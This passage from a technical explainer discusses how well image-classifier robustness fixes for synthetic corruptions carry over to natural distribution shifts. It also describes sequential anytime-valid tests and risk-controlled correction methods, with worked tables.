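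Robustness to corruptions only weakly predicted robustness to this shift. Across the models with a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 correlated at only 0.24. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. A few single corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors of robustness to natural shifts. But models trained on those corruptions were not much more robust to the natural shifts, so the link may not be causal.

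However, transfer is hard to detect on ImageNetV2. Its photographs are not especially noisy or blurred, and the models differed so little in effective robustness that there was not much to predict. The seven natural shifts also amount to fewer than seven independent tests, because four of them come from the same two video collections.

ImageNet-A has a different problem as a test for corrections, because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A corrected ResNet-50 can hardly do worse on it than the original. For models more accurate than a ResNet-50, each extra point of standard accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A, so a small improvement in standard accuracy could look like a large gain in robustness.

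### Shifts where the gains carried over

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed the negative conclusion and introduced four new datasets to test it. One was ImageNet-R, the collection of renditions. Another, Real Blurry Images, contains 1,000 photographs found by searching Flickr for category names plus the word "blurry". The other two, one of storefronts and one of clothing, have their own training sets, so a tester can change one condition at a time, such as the country or the camera's zoom.

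Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the blurry photographs, which is direct evidence that robustness to simulated blur can carry over to real blur. On ImageNet-R, training with DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%.

Results on the storefronts and clothing were much weaker. The table gives each augmentation method's gain over ordinary training, in percentage points, calculated from the published results. The clothing rows use mean average precision, a score out of 100, instead of accuracy.

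| Test images | AugMix | DeepAugment | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | +0.8 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-R renditions | +5.0 | +6.1 | +5.4 |
| Storefronts, same conditions as training | +0.6 | −3.3 | −2.7 |
| Storefronts in France | +1.3 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Clothing, same conditions as training | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.6 |
| Clothing, average of eight changed conditions | +2.2 | +1.2 | +2.0 |

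Moving from North America to France roughly doubled the ordinary network's error on storefronts, from 27% to 57%, and AugMix lowered the error in France by only 1.3 points. On clothing, the gains were no larger under shift than without it, which suggests that the methods improved the models in general rather than making them more robust. A developer who had tested only on ImageNet-R would have expected much larger gains from all three methods.

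The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their facts. Taori and colleagues also tested DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results on blur and renditions a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, but their results on storefronts and clothing show that this validation doesn't extend to natural shifts in general.

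### Similarity as an explanation

Work by Mintun and colleagues suggests a way to reconcile these findings, although their experiments did not cover natural shifts. They found that robustness carries over between transformations with similar effects on an image, and they note that collected datasets mix such low-level changes with changes in content. Real blur resembles simulated blur, and renditions alter texture, as many augmentations do. But French storefronts differ in architecture, which noise and blur do not imitate. On this account, a gain on held-out corruptions should carry over to the part of a natural shift that consists of low-level damage.

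The minimal sample distance can't test this directly, because it compares each photograph with an altered copy of itself, and a blurry picture from Flickr has no sharp copy. A tester with access to the site could photograph the same scenes under both conditions, for example with the old camera and the new one.

Calibration results from Hekler et al. (2025) and Roschewitz et al. (2025) also suggest partial transfer to natural shifts, but they don't show how much of an accuracy gain would carry over. Newer base models complicate the question too, since the web data used to train many of them already includes renditions.

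### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

Some selections of corruptions may stand in for natural shifts better than others. Laugros and colleagues tested this with the 40 corruptions they had sorted into six groups. They generated 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs, which differed in the number of groups used and the number of corruptions drawn from each. For 21 networks, they compared the accuracy lost on each benchmark with the accuracy lost on five natural test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, a set of sketches, and ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

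| Groups | Corruptions from each | Total corruptions | Average correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Two existing benchmarks, one of them ImageNet-C, had average correlations between 0.65 and 0.70, so six corruptions from six different groups predicted the natural shifts slightly better than ImageNet-C's 15 did. When Laugros and colleagues replaced some of the corruptions in 12-corruption benchmarks so that a few groups dominated, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680.

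ImageNetV2 was an exception, since both existing benchmarks predicted it better than the new ones did, with correlations above 0.85. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24, but the two studies used different measures. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which doesn't remove the effect of standard accuracy. They say their networks had comparable standard accuracies, but the networks range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large one pretrained on web images, so differences in general quality may explain part of the correlation.

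These correlations also compare whole networks, while a developer wants to know whether a fix that helps more on corruptions also helps more on natural shifts. The 21 networks include ordinary versions of the robust ones, so someone could calculate each robust network's gain over its ordinary version on both kinds of shift and correlate those gains. For now, the practical lesson is to draw held-out corruptions evenly from groups with different effects.

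### A ladder of claims

How much a developer can claim depends on what was new in the test. The last column gives the unit to resample when calculating an interval.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| It works on these corruptions | The gain on each corruption, with new photographs | Photographs |
| It works on this family | The gain on several members of the family that played no part in development | Corruptions |
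| It works on unlike corruptions | The gain on several held-out families, after checking that their effects differ from those of the development corruptions | Families |
| It works on natural shifts | The gain and the effective robustness on collected data with several kinds of shift | Kinds of natural shift |
| It works at this site | The gain on labelled cases from the site, in the conditions expected there | Cases, or patients or days if cases come in groups |

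Evidence that a fix works on one shift doesn't establish that it works on others. AugMix, for example, helped on renditions but did little for storefronts in France. The claim that a fix works on natural shifts in general is also hard to support with a confidence interval, since even the largest comparison has only seven shifts, and they are partly related.

A developer doesn't always have to start at the top of the table. If a factory's only problem is motion blur from one conveyor belt, a few hundred labelled pictures from that belt are better evidence than any benchmark, though they would provide little evidence about a second factory.

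### Testing a correction as outcomes arrive

At some sites the correct answers arrive one at a time, for example when a laboratory confirms a diagnosis. A developer can run the base and corrected models side by side and compare them as each answer arrives. But repeating an ordinary significance test after every case would make a false positive increasingly likely. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, describes a test that stays valid however often the developer checks the results.

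The test multiplies together one ratio per case:

M_t = product over cases i = 1 to t of [p_corrected(y_i | x_i) / p_base(y_i | x_i)]

Each ratio compares the probabilities that the two models gave to y_i, the correct answer for input x_i. M starts at 1, and the developer stops the test in favour of the correction once M exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%. In this invented run, that happens at the sixth case.

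| Case | Base model's probability | Corrected model's probability | Ratio | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 22.5 |

To see why the limit works, suppose that the base model's probabilities are exactly right. The average ratio for a case is then

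Σ over answers y of p_base(y | x) × [p_corrected(y | x) / p_base(y | x)] = Σ over y of p_corrected(y | x) = 1

M therefore does not tend to grow, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can also reject the corrected predictions if M falls below 0.05. If those predictions are exactly right, the chance of wrongly rejecting them is again at most one in 20.

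The logarithm of M is the corrected model's total advantage in log loss, so a correction that improves log loss by 0.05 per case would need ln(20)/0.05 ≈ 60 cases to bring M to 20.

The developer has to finalize the correction before seeing the outcomes. With test-time adaptation, the test can still reject the base model's predictions, but the result applies to the whole updating procedure. The developer may choose which inputs to label, as long as they choose each one before knowing its answer. Labelling the cases where the two models differ most could save time, but the result would then apply to those cases, not typical ones.

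The weak point is the assumption that the base model's probabilities are right, because they are often wrong under a shift. Choi simulated 5,000 streams of up to 200 numerical outcomes for each setting. When the base predictions were right, one correction crossed the limit in 3.4% of runs, within the guaranteed maximum of 5%. In another setting, the outcomes had shifted and the correction was twice as large as it should have been, so its expected log loss was the same as with no correction. It still crossed the limit in 82% of runs. A crossing is therefore good evidence that the base predictions were wrong, but weaker evidence that the correction is an improvement.

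A developer who mainly cares about accuracy can use the same principle without relying on either model's probabilities. Start at 1 again, multiply by 1.5 whenever the correction fixes a mistake, multiply by 0.5 whenever it breaks a right answer, and otherwise change nothing. The average factor is

1 + 0.5 × [P(fix) − P(break)]

This is at most 1 unless fixes are more likely than breaks, so the limit of 20 again keeps false positives to 5%. Reaching 20 would take around 470 labelled cases for a correction that fixes 5% of cases and breaks 2%.

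### Applying a correction within a harm budget

A correction with a positive gain can still make many individual predictions worse. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models Under Missing Modalities*, apply corrections only to selected cases to limit this harm. They study models that combine several inputs, such as the leads of a heart recording, and then lose some of them in use. Their method, GUARD, leaves the model's weights alone:

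1. Build a candidate correction by blending the model's prediction with the labels of similar past cases, or with the model's own predictions for cases where more inputs were available.
2. On labelled cases, learn a score that estimates whether the correction will help.
3. On n further labelled cases, count the harmful corrections H that each threshold on the score would let through. A correction is harmful if it raises the prediction's loss by more than a set tolerance.
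4. Choose the lowest threshold for which (H + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the harm budget. The threshold can then go higher, to drop corrections with little expected benefit.
5. In use, apply the correction only to cases that score above the threshold.

With 99 labelled cases in step 3 and a budget of 20%, the threshold may let through up to 19 harmful corrections.

Pham Cong and colleagues tested nine model-dataset pairs in 44 conditions with missing or shortened inputs. Average gains ranged from 1.0 point for recognising emotions to 19.0 for recognising activities from body sensors, but these figures are only roughly comparable because each benchmark uses its own measure. In a separate comparison, they measured accuracy throughout and applied the same correction either to every case or only where GUARD allowed it. The table gives the gain in points and the share of all cases with a harmful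 correction.

| Task | Gain, every case | Gain, GUARD | Harmful, every case | Harmful, GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in video | 6.7 | 5.1 | 33.1% | 10.6% |
| Emotion recognition | 1.0 | 0.8 | 31.5% | 8.6% |
| Activity from body sensors | 18.3 | 17.8 | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| Events in video with sound | 8.4 | 8.4 | 30.0% | 17.8% |
| Gestures from muscle signals | 9.2 | 9.2 | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| Heart recordings | 17.0 | 16.5 | 23.9% | 15.0% |
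| Drug and protein binding | 8.5 | 8.4 | 27.5% | 15.0% |

Selecting which cases to correct reduced accuracy only slightly, except on sentiment, and it brought harm within the 20% budget on the six tasks that had exceeded it. But the budget covers all cases, including those GUARD does not correct. Of the corrections it applied, 17% to 32% were harmful, depending on the task. A clinic that needs each correction to be reliable would need a stricter guarantee.

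The guarantee also requires the labelled cases and the later ones to be exchangeable, meaning they could swap places without changing the statistics. In practice, the labelled cases have to come from the same site as the later ones and have the same inputs missing. In the terms used for corruptions, all 44 conditions were development conditions, so the gains are evidence for the last claim in the ladder but not for any claim about unseen shifts. Pham Cong and colleagues don't claim that the guarantee extends to a person absent from the labelled data.

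Moving the whole correction to a different pattern of missing inputs lowered accuracy below the uncorrected model's on three tasks. Harm reached 23% on sentiment, 22% on emotion and 52% on gestures. Even with labels from the right mixture of patterns, a single threshold can hide a pattern with high harm. On emotion recognition, harm reached 29% for the worst pattern, and a separate threshold for each pattern lowered it to at most 19%.

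The guarantee also doesn't cover gradual drift, such as a sensor slowly losing precision. A developer can watch for drift by labelling a random sample of cases and reversing the accuracy test, so that each break multiplies the total by 1.5 and each fix multiplies it by 0.5. The developer should restart the total regularly, because a long successful period would push it so low that later harm would be slow to show. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, but with monthly restarts, raising the limit from 20 to 240 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%.
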